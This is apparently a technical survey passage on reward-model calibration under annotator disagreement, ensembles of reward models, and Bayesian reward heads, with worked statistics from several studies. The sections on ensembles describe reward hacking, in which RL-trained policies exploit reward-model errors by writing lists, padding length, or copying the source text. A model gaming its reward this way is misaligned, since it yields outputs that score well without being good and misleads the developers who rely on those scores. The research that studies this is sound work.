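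With more than two options, the probabilities can go wrong too. Suppose the assistant can discuss campus visits, give an overview of financial aid, or describe the Pell Grant. This time 60% of customers rank the topics in that order. The other 40% want the aid overview most, then the Pell Grant, then campus visits. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives:

| Comparison | Preference share | Model's probability |
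|---|---|---|
| Campus visits over aid overview | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Campus visits over Pell Grant | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Aid overview over Pell Grant | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The preferences contain no cycle, and most customers prefer campus visits to either alternative. But the aid overview wins 70% of its comparisons on average and campus visits win 60%, so the model ranks the overview first. Each of the model's probabilities is off by about 0.18, and more data of the same kind would not reduce the error. If the data contained no comparisons with the Pell Grant, the model would correctly give campus visits a 0.60 probability of being preferred to the overview. Its confidence about two responses can therefore depend on what else annotators compared.

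Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer the Pell Grant to the aid overview, campus visits would rank first.

A divisive response can also end up with the same score as a mediocre one. In a synthetic experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues used options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 are worth their number to everyone. Those from 0.8 upwards are worth twice their number to half the people and nothing to the other half. Option 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, but its Borda count is 0.5, the same as option 0.4, which everyone values at 0.4. The researchers' model learned scores that closely followed the Borda counts.

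These limits matter less when a dataset has only two responses to each prompt, because such a dataset cannot contain a cycle and a flexible enough network could fit every share in it. The limits become more important when developers use the model to rank many responses to one prompt, as in best-of-N sampling.

### Confidence on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models are less confident when people disagree. For each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they trained one Bradley–Terry model on majority labels and one on every annotator's label. All the models were based on the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On about 500 held-out pairs per dataset, they averaged the probability each model gave to whichever response it preferred. This average can't fall below 0.5.

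| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed: nobody preferred the response the majority rejected | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Contested | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Contested, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

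On MultiPref, the models were about as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, they were less confident on contested pairs, but only by 0.03 to 0.04. In all four columns, confidence was higher on the strongly contested pairs than on contested pairs in general.

The models were less confident on ties. The MultiPref model trained on majority labels was 0.12 less confident on ties than on agreed pairs, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Low confidence therefore seems to indicate that two responses are about equally good, not that people are divided over them. A smaller study, *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), is consistent with this. It compared a public reward model's probabilities with estimated preference shares. The average error was 0.18 when the two responses were paraphrases and 0.24 when they were distinguishable, though only 26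 of the 150 pairs were paraphrases.

Reward models are probably confident on strongly contested pairs because the responses differ so much. If one answer is seven times as long as the other, annotators who like detail and those who like brevity will both have strong preferences. A model that has learned that longer answers usually win will give the long answer a much higher score. The margin then reflects the difference in length and the average preference, with little effect from the annotators who prefer short answers.

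Zhang and colleagues also measured how well a small margin identifies pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. The majority-label Bradley–Terry model had an AUROC of 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, and the other Bradley–Terry model had 0.438 and 0.489. Two HelpSteer2 models that predicted the 1-to-5 helpfulness ratings directly did no better, at 0.488 and 0.481.

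All six results are below 0.5, and Zhang and colleagues describe the models as slightly worse than random. The test sets are too small to support the word "worse." For a score that carries no information, the standard error of an AUROC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of positive cases and $n_0$ the number of negative ones. The MultiPref test set has 74 pairs with significant preferences on both sides and 127 agreed pairs, which gives a standard error of 0.042. If all 426 other pairs count as negatives, it is 0.036. An AUROC therefore has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, so even 0.438 is compatible with guessing. The differences between training on majority labels and on all labels, at most 0.02, are also well within chance.

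But a margin of error of 0.08 is small enough to rule out an AUROC of 0.60 for any of these models. They also probably do worse than the best models in the same experiment that predict a range of rewards, which reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Those scores are about 0.16 higher, a difference of nearly three standard errors even if the errors of the two AUROCs are independent.

Label errors lower the best possible AUROC but cannot fully explain results near 0.5, since a model that predicted the preference shares correctly should still do much better than guessing. If the negatives include ties, that could explain part of the result, because the models' low confidence on ties would count as a false alarm.

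### Calibration on average

These results seem to conflict with findings that reward models are well calibrated, such as Gleave and Irving's. The results of Zhang and colleagues show how both can be true. They report each model's accuracy against the labels of all annotators, which can be set beside its average confidence:

| Training data | Average confidence | Accuracy | AUROC for contested pairs |
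|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 0.762 | 0.663 | 0.458 |
| MultiPref, all labels | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.438 |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 0.725 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | 0.688 | 0.678 | 0.489 |

On average, the models trained on all labels are almost exactly as confident as they are accurate. The MultiPref model trained on majority labels is overconfident by ten percentage points, as expected of a model that has learned to predict the winner of a vote, and the HelpSteer2 model by four. The comparison is rough because the average confidence includes ties, which the accuracy figure may leave out. Even when the averages match, the probabilities may be wrong at particular levels of confidence. Still, training on all labels appears to fix most of the overconfidence without making contested pairs any easier to find.

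A calibrated probability combines uncertainty from disagreement among people with uncertainty from what the model hasn't learned. The MultiPref model trained on all labels has an average confidence of 0.669 on agreed pairs and 0.663 on contested ones. On the agreed pairs, the annotators prefer the same response, but the model often can't predict which one. On the contested pairs, a confidence of about two thirds may be close to the proportion of people who prefer the response the model scores higher. The probabilities can match how often the next label favors that response in both cases, but a system that used them to decide when to ask the user would ask about the wrong pairs.

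This suggests that better models would be better at finding contested pairs. As a calibrated model learns to pick the winner on agreed pairs, its confidence on them has to rise towards 1, while its confidence on a pair that splits people 60 to 40 has to stay near 0.60. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on small datasets, so AUROCs near 0.5 may not be typical of stronger reward models. They also plotted margins for two much larger public models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion), but reported AUROCs only for their own models. Even a perfect single-score model could not distinguish an even split from a tie, since the right margin is zero for both.

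### Rescaling the probabilities

The cheapest way to correct overconfidence leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. Temperature scaling divides every margin by the same number $T$, chosen to minimize the loss on held-out labels:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{T}\right)$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence. On MultiPref, the majority-label model has an average confidence of 0.762 and an accuracy of 0.663. If its confidence were 0.762 on every pair, a $T$ of about 1.7 would lower it to match the accuracy.

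However, the division doesn't change which pairs have the smallest margins. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the margins also preserves the ranking of pairs by confidence, so the AUROC stays at 0.458. The developer gets better probabilities and can interpret a threshold such as 0.70 as a probability, but a system that can ask about only 100 pairs will still pick the same 100.

Histogram binning groups held-out pairs by confidence and replaces the probability in each group with the observed frequency. If the model's preference matches the label on only 70% of pairs near 0.9, the method replaces 0.9 with 0.7. Unlike temperature scaling, it can reorder groups if the model's preferences match labels less often at 0.9 than at 0.8. But it cannot separate pairs with the same margin, and most of the problem comes from agreed and contested pairs with similar margins. A correction needs other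 information to separate those, such as the type of prompt or the difference in length.

A correction fitted on one dataset may also fail on another. In Padmakumar and colleagues' test, the correlation between the model's probabilities and the estimated preference shares fell from 0.73 on pairs from the four training datasets to 0.38 on pairs from two others. Rescaling the margins for the new datasets could correct the model's overall confidence but would not restore the lost information about which response people prefer.

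Liu and colleagues treat the probabilities from recalibrated reward models as estimates of the share of people who prefer each response, and use them to calculate how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a careful annotator from a careless one. For three of their four datasets, the expert would need between 100 and 500 labels, because most of the probabilities are close to 0.5, which on this reading means even careful people would often disagree. But recalibrating against one label per pair can't show that people are divided on those pairs. If they mostly agree, an expert would need to inspect fewer labels.

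### Changing the training data

Training on vote shares, also called soft labels, replaces the label "A" with the fraction of annotators who chose A. If $k$ of $n$ annotators chose A, the loss is

$$-\frac{k}{n}\log\sigma(r_A - r_B) - \frac{n-k}{n}\log\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

This is the average loss over the $n$ individual labels. Training on vote shares is therefore the same as training on all labels, except for ties and the extra weight of pairs with more votes. So the experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows roughly what vote shares can do for models of this size. Vote shares lower average confidence to about the right level but leave the AUROC for contested pairs near 0.5.

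A developer might instead remove contested pairs from the training data. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how this affects accuracy, using comparisons of summaries. Some pairs had many votes, including one that split 22 annotators 11 to 11 and one on which all 22 agreed. The researchers trained four 13-billion-parameter reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, chosen for high agreement, for low agreement, for a spread of agreement levels, or at random.

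The model trained on a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate on 1,267 test comparisons, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that high-agreement pairs often have obvious differences in quality, so the model learns less from them. They did not measure calibration, but removing contested pairs would probably harm calibration too, since the model would train on few examples where a small margin is correct.

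Padmakumar and colleagues tried to correct confidence on subjective pairs when each has only one human label. They had the language model Llama-3 70B vote ten times on each training pair, with some randomness, and used the split to change the loss to

$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m), \qquad m = \frac{|k-5|}{5}$$

where $k$ is the number of votes for the first response. If the votes split evenly, $m$ is zero and the loss is the usual one. If they are unanimous, $m$ is 1 and the reward margin has to be larger by 1 to reach the same loss. Unlike temperature scaling, this can change the ranking of pairs, because it spreads scores further apart where the votes agree.

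To test the method, the researchers asked three annotators to guess how many out of ten people would prefer each response, and averaged the guesses. On 106 pairs whose prompts allow several good answers, the average error of the model's probabilities fell from 0.263 to 0.234, and their correlation with the guesses rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On 44 pairs with a single correct answer, the correlation stayed at 0.80.

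The improvement is small for a test of 106 pairs. Each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, although testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The researchers also downloaded the baseline ready-made, but trained the new model themselves and chose its learning rate on validation data, so some of the gain may come from that training rather than from the votes.

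In theory, the changed loss pulls predicted probabilities away from the share of people who prefer each response. If 80% of people and eight of Llama's ten votes favor A, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.86 instead of 0.80. Temperature scaling after training could reduce this distortion, but it could not correct pairs where Llama's votes are unanimous and people are divided, because the changed loss pushes the two scores in those pairs apart when they should be close.

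## Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models, or of scoring heads on one network, trained for the same task. Developers use the spread of the members' scores as a measure of uncertainty. Unlike a single reward model, an ensemble could in principle separate uncertainty due to missing knowledge from human disagreement, because its members are a sample of the weight settings that remain plausible after training. In practice, the spread captures only part of the first kind of uncertainty, and it doesn't measure how divided people are.

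### Building the members

Two copies of a network that see the same data in the same order end up identical, so the developer has to introduce differences. Varying only the final layer takes the least compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring heads on one network, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, also gave one network several heads, but let training change the shared network as well. With low-rank adapters (LoRA), each member gets its own small set of added weights that alters every layer, while the original weights stay fixed. Gleave and Irving copied the entire pretrained network for each member, put a new random final layer on each copy, and trained all the weights.

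The training data can differ too. In a bootstrap ensemble, each member is trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. Gleave and Irving gave each comparison a weight of either 2 or 0 with equal probability, separately for each member. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) instead trained every member on all the data, because training on less makes each member worse. Its members differed only in the random initialization of the final layer and the order of the examples.

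Introducing differences between ensemble members during pretraining takes the most compute. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. The random seed determined the initial weights and the sample of text each version was trained on. Models from different pretraining runs may start with different learned features of language, whereas copies of one pretrained model all start with the same ones.

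### Mean, spread and a common zero

For $K$ members that give a response the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the usual estimates are

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2}$$

These formulas assume that the members' scores have a common zero, which Bradley–Terry training does not guarantee. Adding a constant to all of a member's scores for a prompt does not change its reward margins. Suppose one member scores two responses 5.0 and 3.6, and another scores them −1.0 and −2.4. Both have a margin of 1.4, but the sample standard deviation of their scores for the first response is 4.2, entirely because of the arbitrary constants. The lowest or median score would be equally meaningless.

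Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty to the loss, proportional to $(r_A + r_B)^2$, which pulls the two scores in each training pair towards opposite sides of zero. In the example, both members would then score the responses 0.7 and −0.7, and the spread would vanish. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and calls it a crucial step that developers often overlook. It adds a second penalty that keeps each head near its own random starting weights, so that training doesn't make the heads too similar.

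Another solution is to measure the spread of the members' probabilities instead of their scores, as Gleave and Irving did, since the constants cancel out. The average takes the members' disagreement into account only if their margins are converted to probabilities first. For example, if two members have margins of 3 and −1, their probabilities are 0.95 and 0.27, with an average of 0.61. Averaging the margins first gives 1, which converts to 0.73.

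### Splitting the uncertainty

Let $p_k$ be member $k$'s probability that a person prefers A, and $\bar p$ the average over members. The entropy of a probability, $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, is 1 bit at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. The ensemble's total entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{disagreement between members}}$$

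The disagreement term is never negative, and it is zero only when all members give the same probability. It also equals the average information, in bits, that a label drawn from a randomly chosen member's prediction gives about which member was chosen.

| Members' probabilities for A | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
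| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| All 0.80 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0 |
| Half 0.90, half 0.70 | 0.722 | 0.675 | 0.047 |

Developers usually read the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty. If that reading is right, a pair that divides people evenly should look like the first row once the members have enough data, with every member giving 0.50. A system that asked users only when the ensemble's spread was large would never ask about such a pair.

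With little data, the spread can still be somewhat larger on contested pairs. If each member estimates the preference share from its own bootstrap sample of 25 labels, the standard deviation between members is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/25}$, which is 0.10 for an even split and 0.04 when 95% of people prefer A. With 2,500 labels, these fall to 0.01 and 0.004. Spread may therefore correlate with human disagreement in a small dataset, but only because averaging out the noise takes more labels when people are divided. Consistent with this, Coste and colleagues found much higher variance between members from the start when they reversed a quarter of the training labels.

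Average member entropy is a more natural measure of human disagreement, but it depends on the confidence of ordinary reward models. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the confidence of such models was no better than guessing at identifying contested pairs. Averaging several models removes some random error but adds no information about who disagrees.

Members can also agree when they all lack the same knowledge. If none of them can check arithmetic, they may all give the better-looking solution a probability of 0.80, and the split would count all the uncertainty as aleatoric. The form of the model can also cause identical mistakes. In the earlier example of campus visits and the aid overview, every member would converge on 42% instead of the true 60%, with no spread to indicate the error.

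### Gleave and Irving's test on summaries

Most of the summaries in Gleave and Irving's study were of Reddit posts, and the models came in three sizes, from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The models were well calibrated, and their calibration improved with size and more data. They were not especially accurate, however, and matched the human label on only 61% to 65% of pairs of Reddit summaries.

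The researchers then used the ensemble for active learning, in which the model chooses the examples that people label. If a large spread indicates missing knowledge, labels on those pairs should teach the model more than labels on random pairs. At each step, a 417-million-parameter ensemble considered 16 random comparisons and requested the label of one, up to a total of 4,096 labels. The researchers compared four ways to choose:

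- the pair with the largest variance between members' probabilities
- the pair with a probability closest to 0.5
- the pair containing the summary that a randomly picked member scored highest
- a random pair

None of the first three significantly outperformed random choice. Gleave and Irving suspect that choosing pairs with predicted probabilities near 0.5 favours those with noisy labels, so each label provides little information. That cannot explain why choosing by variance also failed, because variance is supposed to exclude label noise.

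Active learning can fail for several reasons, including a dataset in which all pairs are about equally informative, so the researchers directly tested whether an ensemble's variance tracked its error. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated it as an oracle, then trained ensembles on a subset of the pairs with labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities. They therefore knew the true probability for each pair and could calculate each ensemble's true error. The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Bootstrap sampling made no significant difference.

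A rank correlation of 0.36 means that spread predicts error only weakly. If the two have a roughly normal relationship after ranking, then of two random pairs, the one with the larger spread has the larger error about 62% of the time. Even this may overstate how well the method works, because the oracle is also a reward model, and any misconception it shares with the ensemble members counts as correct.

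Gleave and Irving attribute the weak correlation to a lack of diversity, because all members started from the same pretrained model. They also suggest that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough, judging by the improvement from 3 to 42 members. This seems optimistic, because adding members gives a more precise estimate of the spread among models of that kind but can't reveal an error that all of them make.

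### Errors that members share

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the explanation about pretraining. They fine-tuned each of their five pretrained models five times, which produced 25 reward models for each task and size. The sizes ranged from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size seemed interchangeable on ordinary test data. The 25 largest averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

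The reward models differed much more when choosing among new outputs. Given 16 summaries of the same post, two of the largest models from the same pretraining run picked the same favourite 57% of the time, and two from different runs did so 40% of the time. Random choices would agree 6% of the time. Models with nearly equal accuracy can therefore disagree about which output is best, and an ensemble whose members share a pretraining run will underestimate this uncertainty.

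More diverse ensembles also led to better outputs. In best-of-64 sampling, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the unoptimized policy 85.3% of the time when the selection used a single reward model. The rate was 87.3% when the selection used the mean score of five models from one pretraining run, and 90.0% when the five came from different runs.

Most of this gain comes from averaging the models' scores rather than from penalizing their spread. When Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation from the mean, the rate for the diverse ensemble was 89.5%, compared with 90.0% for the plain mean. Subtraction helped slightly for the smallest models, but the plain mean was usually the best method or close to it. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) obtained a similar result on accuracy with four-member ensembles based on a 1.1-billion-parameter model.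 On a test of helpfulness, the mean score picked the human-preferred response 55.0% of the time, the lowest score 54.8%, and the mean minus a variance penalty 54.6%.

Even the diverse ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues did not prevent reward hacking, in which a policy finds outputs that score well without being good. The researchers trained policies with reinforcement learning and looked for drastic changes in their outputs:

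| Task | What the policy learned to do | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Write answers as lists | About 50% of answers, against 8% in the human preference data |
| Reddit summaries | Write longer summaries and copy more of the post | Length and copying both roughly doubled |
| Factual news summaries | Write short summaries with fewer numbers | Both length and the use of numbers fell rapidly |

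The policies trained on individual ensemble members tended to behave in the same ways. In the human data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so every member could learn to reward length, and none had seen summaries that were far too long. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad examples but can agree on wrong scores far from the training data.

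Coste and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. With best-of-N sampling from up to 12,500 responses, they saw no decline in true quality when they selected responses by the ensemble's lowest score or by its mean score minus a variance penalty. With PPO, both methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Coste and colleagues trained all five members of each ensemble from one pretrained model, so their ensembles were no more diverse. The main difference is how they defined true quality. They used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to choose the winner in each training pair and later to score the finished policies. If the gold model scores long answers higher, those answers are better by definition, and a policy that learns to write them hasn't exploited any error. With human labels, a preference for slightly longer answers can turn into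 a reward for padding that no annotator wanted.

Coste and colleagues simulated human disagreement by reversing 25% of the labels, apparently without regard to content. These reversals have no pattern for the ensemble's members to learn, so the resulting errors on new responses probably differ between members, and an ensemble can detect such errors or average them out. Annotators who favour confident prose or neat formatting produce errors with a pattern, which every member learns. Random reversals also make every pair equally contested, as if 75% of annotators preferred the gold model's choice each time, so the experiment can't show whether the spread of members' scores identifies the pairs people disagree about.

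Both results can be right. Ensembles protect against the mistakes of individual members, and Coste and colleagues created conditions in which those mistakes were the main problem. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for dialogue and Reddit summaries, so their result is the better guide to ordinary reward models. But they also relied on models to judge the outputs. One judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, and a judge without that training detected more reward hacking.

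Ahmed and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with three heads on a shared 1.3-billion-parameter network. The policy reached about the same gold score as it did with three complete models. Sharing the network saves a useful amount of memory, but the gold-model design can't reveal errors that the heads share with each other and with the gold model.

### What selection does to calibration

Reward hacking through reinforcement learning is an extreme case of a simpler statistical effect. Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good responses, and a reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The response with the highest score is the one with the highest error, which averages about 1.77. A developer who keeps that response therefore overestimates its quality by about 1.77 standard deviations on average. With 64 responses,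 the average overestimate grows to about 2.3.

An ensemble reduces this only as far as its members make different errors. If the correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$, the error of the mean of $K$ members has variance

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

while the variance between members is $1-\rho$. For the best of 16 equally good responses, this gives:

| Correlation between members' errors | Overestimate, one model | Overestimate, five members | Overestimate, unlimited members | Spread between members |
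|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0.79 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 1.77 | 1.69 | 1.68 | 0.32 |

The spread among ensemble members is smallest where the ensemble overestimates the most. If the members' errors are normally distributed with equal variance, their spread is also independent of their mean, so the response selected from 16 has on average the same spread as the other 15. A penalty on spread helps only if the members' individual errors are larger for some responses than for others. Selection then favours those responses, which can be identified by their larger spread.

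Data from Eisenstein and colleagues allow a rough check. With their largest models, a random summary of a Reddit post averaged 0.67. The best of 16 summaries averaged 2.45 on the model that selected it, 2.26 on models with the same pretraining, and 2.02 on models with different pretraining. By the last measure, 76% of the apparent improvement was real. The proportion was the same for the best of 2 and the best of 64, as expected if a fixed fraction of the variation in scores is error peculiar to one model. The gap between the selecting model's score and the score from models with different pretraining grew from 0.15 for the best of 2 to 0.53 for the best of 64. The true overestimate is probably larger, because all these models were trained on the same human labels.

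Good calibration on test pairs doesn't rule out this problem, because calibration is averaged over many prompts. A model may be overconfident on prompts where all responses are equally good and underconfident on prompts where they differ widely, and these errors can cancel in a test. If the highest-scoring of 16 equally good responses scores 1.77 and a typical one scores zero, the model assigns a probability of 0.85 to the first being preferred over the second, when the true probability is 0.50.

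A model whose scores were the best possible estimates given its evidence would avoid this effect. It would score the 16 responses equally, or nearly so, because its evidence didn't favour any of them. But a developer can check whether scores are this accurate only on responses like those in the test set. Once reinforcement learning has produced a policy that writes half its answers as lists, a calibration test on data where 8% of responses are lists provides little evidence about the model's scores for those answers.

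The spread of the members' scores can give a partial warning during training. When Coste and colleagues optimized the mean score with noisy labels, the variance between members rose about 2.5-fold, a sign that the policy was exploiting the errors of individual members. With a variance penalty, it rose only about 20%. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that reward models' rankings of outputs diverged as training went on, especially between models from different pretraining runs. But the members all still rewarded lists and length, so a developer who monitored only the spread could miss the most visible changes in the outputs.

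### Newer tests, and the scarcity of human votes

Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly examine whether the spread among ensemble members predicts a reward model's errors, not whether it predicts annotators' votes. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) reports results for a five-member ensemble on 37,614 pairs of responses. The variance of the members' probabilities averaged 0.0100 on pairs where the ensemble disagreed with a synthetic oracle and 0.0057 where it agreed.

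Part of this difference may come from converting reward margins to probabilities. A standard deviation of 0.4 in the margin becomes a standard deviation of about 0.10 in a probability near 0.5, but only 0.04 in a probability near 0.9. The variance of probabilities is therefore larger on close calls, where models also make more mistakes. The distance of a single model's probability from 0.5 might predict the same mistakes, so a fair test would compare the ensemble's variance with that simpler measure.

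*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compares several uncertainty estimation methods by how accurate a model's predictions are after discarding the most uncertain ones. Ensembles generally did better than discarding predictions at random, which is a weak baseline, but not consistently across three datasets. *RewardUQ* tested methods including ensembles of small heads on language models of up to 32 billion parameters, and found none that was always best. However, its test data label only a single winner for each pair.

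*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* reports that ten reward-model heads trained on the same data gave different scores to the same responses, and interprets this as meaningful variation in learned preferences. The evidence for that interpretation is weak, because the paper measures the variance in the heads' scores for a single response, which could include the arbitrary constants that Bradley–Terry training allows in each head's scores. Even if the heads did learn different preferences, this variation need not match how people disagree.

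*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing an ensemble against human votes. It trains the members to stand in for people with different preferences. Given responses A and B, each member votes for the one it scores higher, and the ensemble's prediction is the weighted share of votes for A. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if this share matches the share of annotators who prefer A, for every pair. Disagreement between members then directly predicts human disagreement, and it should stay large on a contested pair however much data the developer collects.

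A small ensemble can do this well in theory. If its members were eight randomly chosen people with equal weights, the expected squared error of their vote share would be at most 1/32, or about 0.03. But the members need not correspond to real groups, because, as Halpern and colleagues note, infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences produce the same vote shares on pairs.

The researchers trained eight models in sequence, all based on Llama-3-8B. The first learned to predict the annotators' vote shares. Each later model learned to correct the remaining error, and the researchers readjusted all the weights after adding it. They tested the result on held-out prompts from MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries, and on a dataset with simulated preferences. Ensembles of only two to four models had a lower squared error than any single model could achieve by always predicting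 a unanimous choice.

That comparison is too easy. If a fraction $m$ of annotators chose the majority's response, a model that predicted unanimity for that response would have a squared error of $(1-m)^2$. A model that predicted 0.50 for every pair, regardless of the responses or the annotators, would have an error of $(m-0.5)^2$. The first error minus the second is $0.75 - m$. The average majority share was 63% in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in the Reddit summaries, so predicting 0.50 everywhere would beat the best possible all-or-nothing model by 0.12 on MultiPref and about 0.01 on HelpSteer2, and lose by 0.09 on the summaries. On MultiPref in particular, an ensemble could beat the all-or-nothing model without identifying which pairs people disagree on. A more informative comparison would use the probabilities of a single Bradley–Terry model trained on the same vote shares.

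There is therefore very little direct evidence on whether the spread of an ordinary ensemble follows annotators' votes. Researchers could already run a first test using the individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each pair, they could compute the average member entropy and the disagreement between members, then measure how well each one separates contested pairs from agreed ones. They could then repeat the test with ensembles trained on more and more labels. If spread reflects limited data, any link between it and contested pairs should weaken as the training set grows.

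## Bayesian reward heads

A Bayesian reward head puts a probability distribution over the weights of a reward model's last layer, so each score comes with a standard deviation. An ensemble represents the plausible weights with a handful of trained copies, while a Bayesian head describes them with a formula. The developer therefore trains only one model, which takes less compute. But the standard deviation measures how precisely the votes determine a score, so it can be very small even when voters are evenly split.

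### From fixed features to a standard deviation

The common version freezes the language model. For each prompt and response, it computes an embedding $z$, a list of numbers that summarizes the text. A linear head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score $r = \theta^\top z$. The reward margin between two responses is $\theta^\top d$, where $d = z_A - z_B$ is the difference between their embeddings.

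Before looking at any votes, the developer assumes that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. The number $\lambda$ is the prior precision, and a large value means that the weights are probably close to zero. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a setting of the weights after the votes is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives the votes. The negative logarithm of this product is, up to a constant,

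$$J(\theta) = \sum_i -\log\sigma(\theta^\top d_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $d_i$ is the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The weights that minimize $J$ are the most probable ones, $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$, and the developer finds them by ordinary training with a penalty on large weights.

The full distribution has no simple formula, so the developer uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces $J$ with a parabola around its minimum. The slope is zero there, which leaves only the curvature:

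$$J(\theta) \approx J(\theta_{\text{MAP}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}})^\top H\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}})$$

A distribution whose negative logarithm is a parabola is normal. The weights are therefore approximately normal, with mean $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. For this loss, the curvature is

$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the chosen response. Strong curvature means that a small change in the weights would make the votes much less likely. A score is a weighted sum of normal variables, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$. The standard deviation of a margin is $\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}$.

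$H$ has an entry for every pair of weights, so developers apply the approximation to a small head. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) used it on about 512 weights, which gives roughly 262,000 entries. Using it on all 70 million weights of their language model would give about 5 quadrillion.

Scores can be very uncertain even when the margin between them is not. Suppose two responses have embeddings (5, 1) and (5, 0), and the two responses in every pair compared so far had the same first number. The votes then provide no information about the first weight, so with a prior precision of 1, each score has a standard deviation of about 5. But the first number cancels out of the margin, and ten votes on this pair are enough to bring the margin's standard deviation below 1.

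The formula also treats the embeddings as given. If a language model can't check arithmetic, a right and a wrong solution may have almost the same embedding. Then $d$ is close to zero, and so are the margin and its standard deviation. The head outputs a probability of about 0.50 with almost no epistemic uncertainty, the same output it should give for a pair that split thousands of voters evenly.

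### Ten votes on one pair

To see what the uncertainty depends on, suppose the embeddings of two responses differ by 1 in a single feature, so the margin equals that feature's weight. The prior precision is 1, and ten people vote on the pair.

*RewardUQ* leaves out the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$, which changes whenever the weights do and would require recomputing the sum after every update. Without it, $H$ is 10 + 1 = 11 and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{11} \approx 0.30$, whether the vote is 5–5 or 10–0, because swapping the winner and the loser only reverses the sign of $d_i$ and leaves $d_i d_i^\top$ unchanged. A developer could therefore calculate the standard deviation from the list of pairs alone, before anyone had voted. If it correlates with human disagreement, that can only be because people happen to disagree more about unusual kinds of responses.

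With the usual weights, the votes do matter:

| Votes | Most probable margin | Probability of the first response | SD of margin, unweighted | SD of margin, usual weights | SD of probability, usual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
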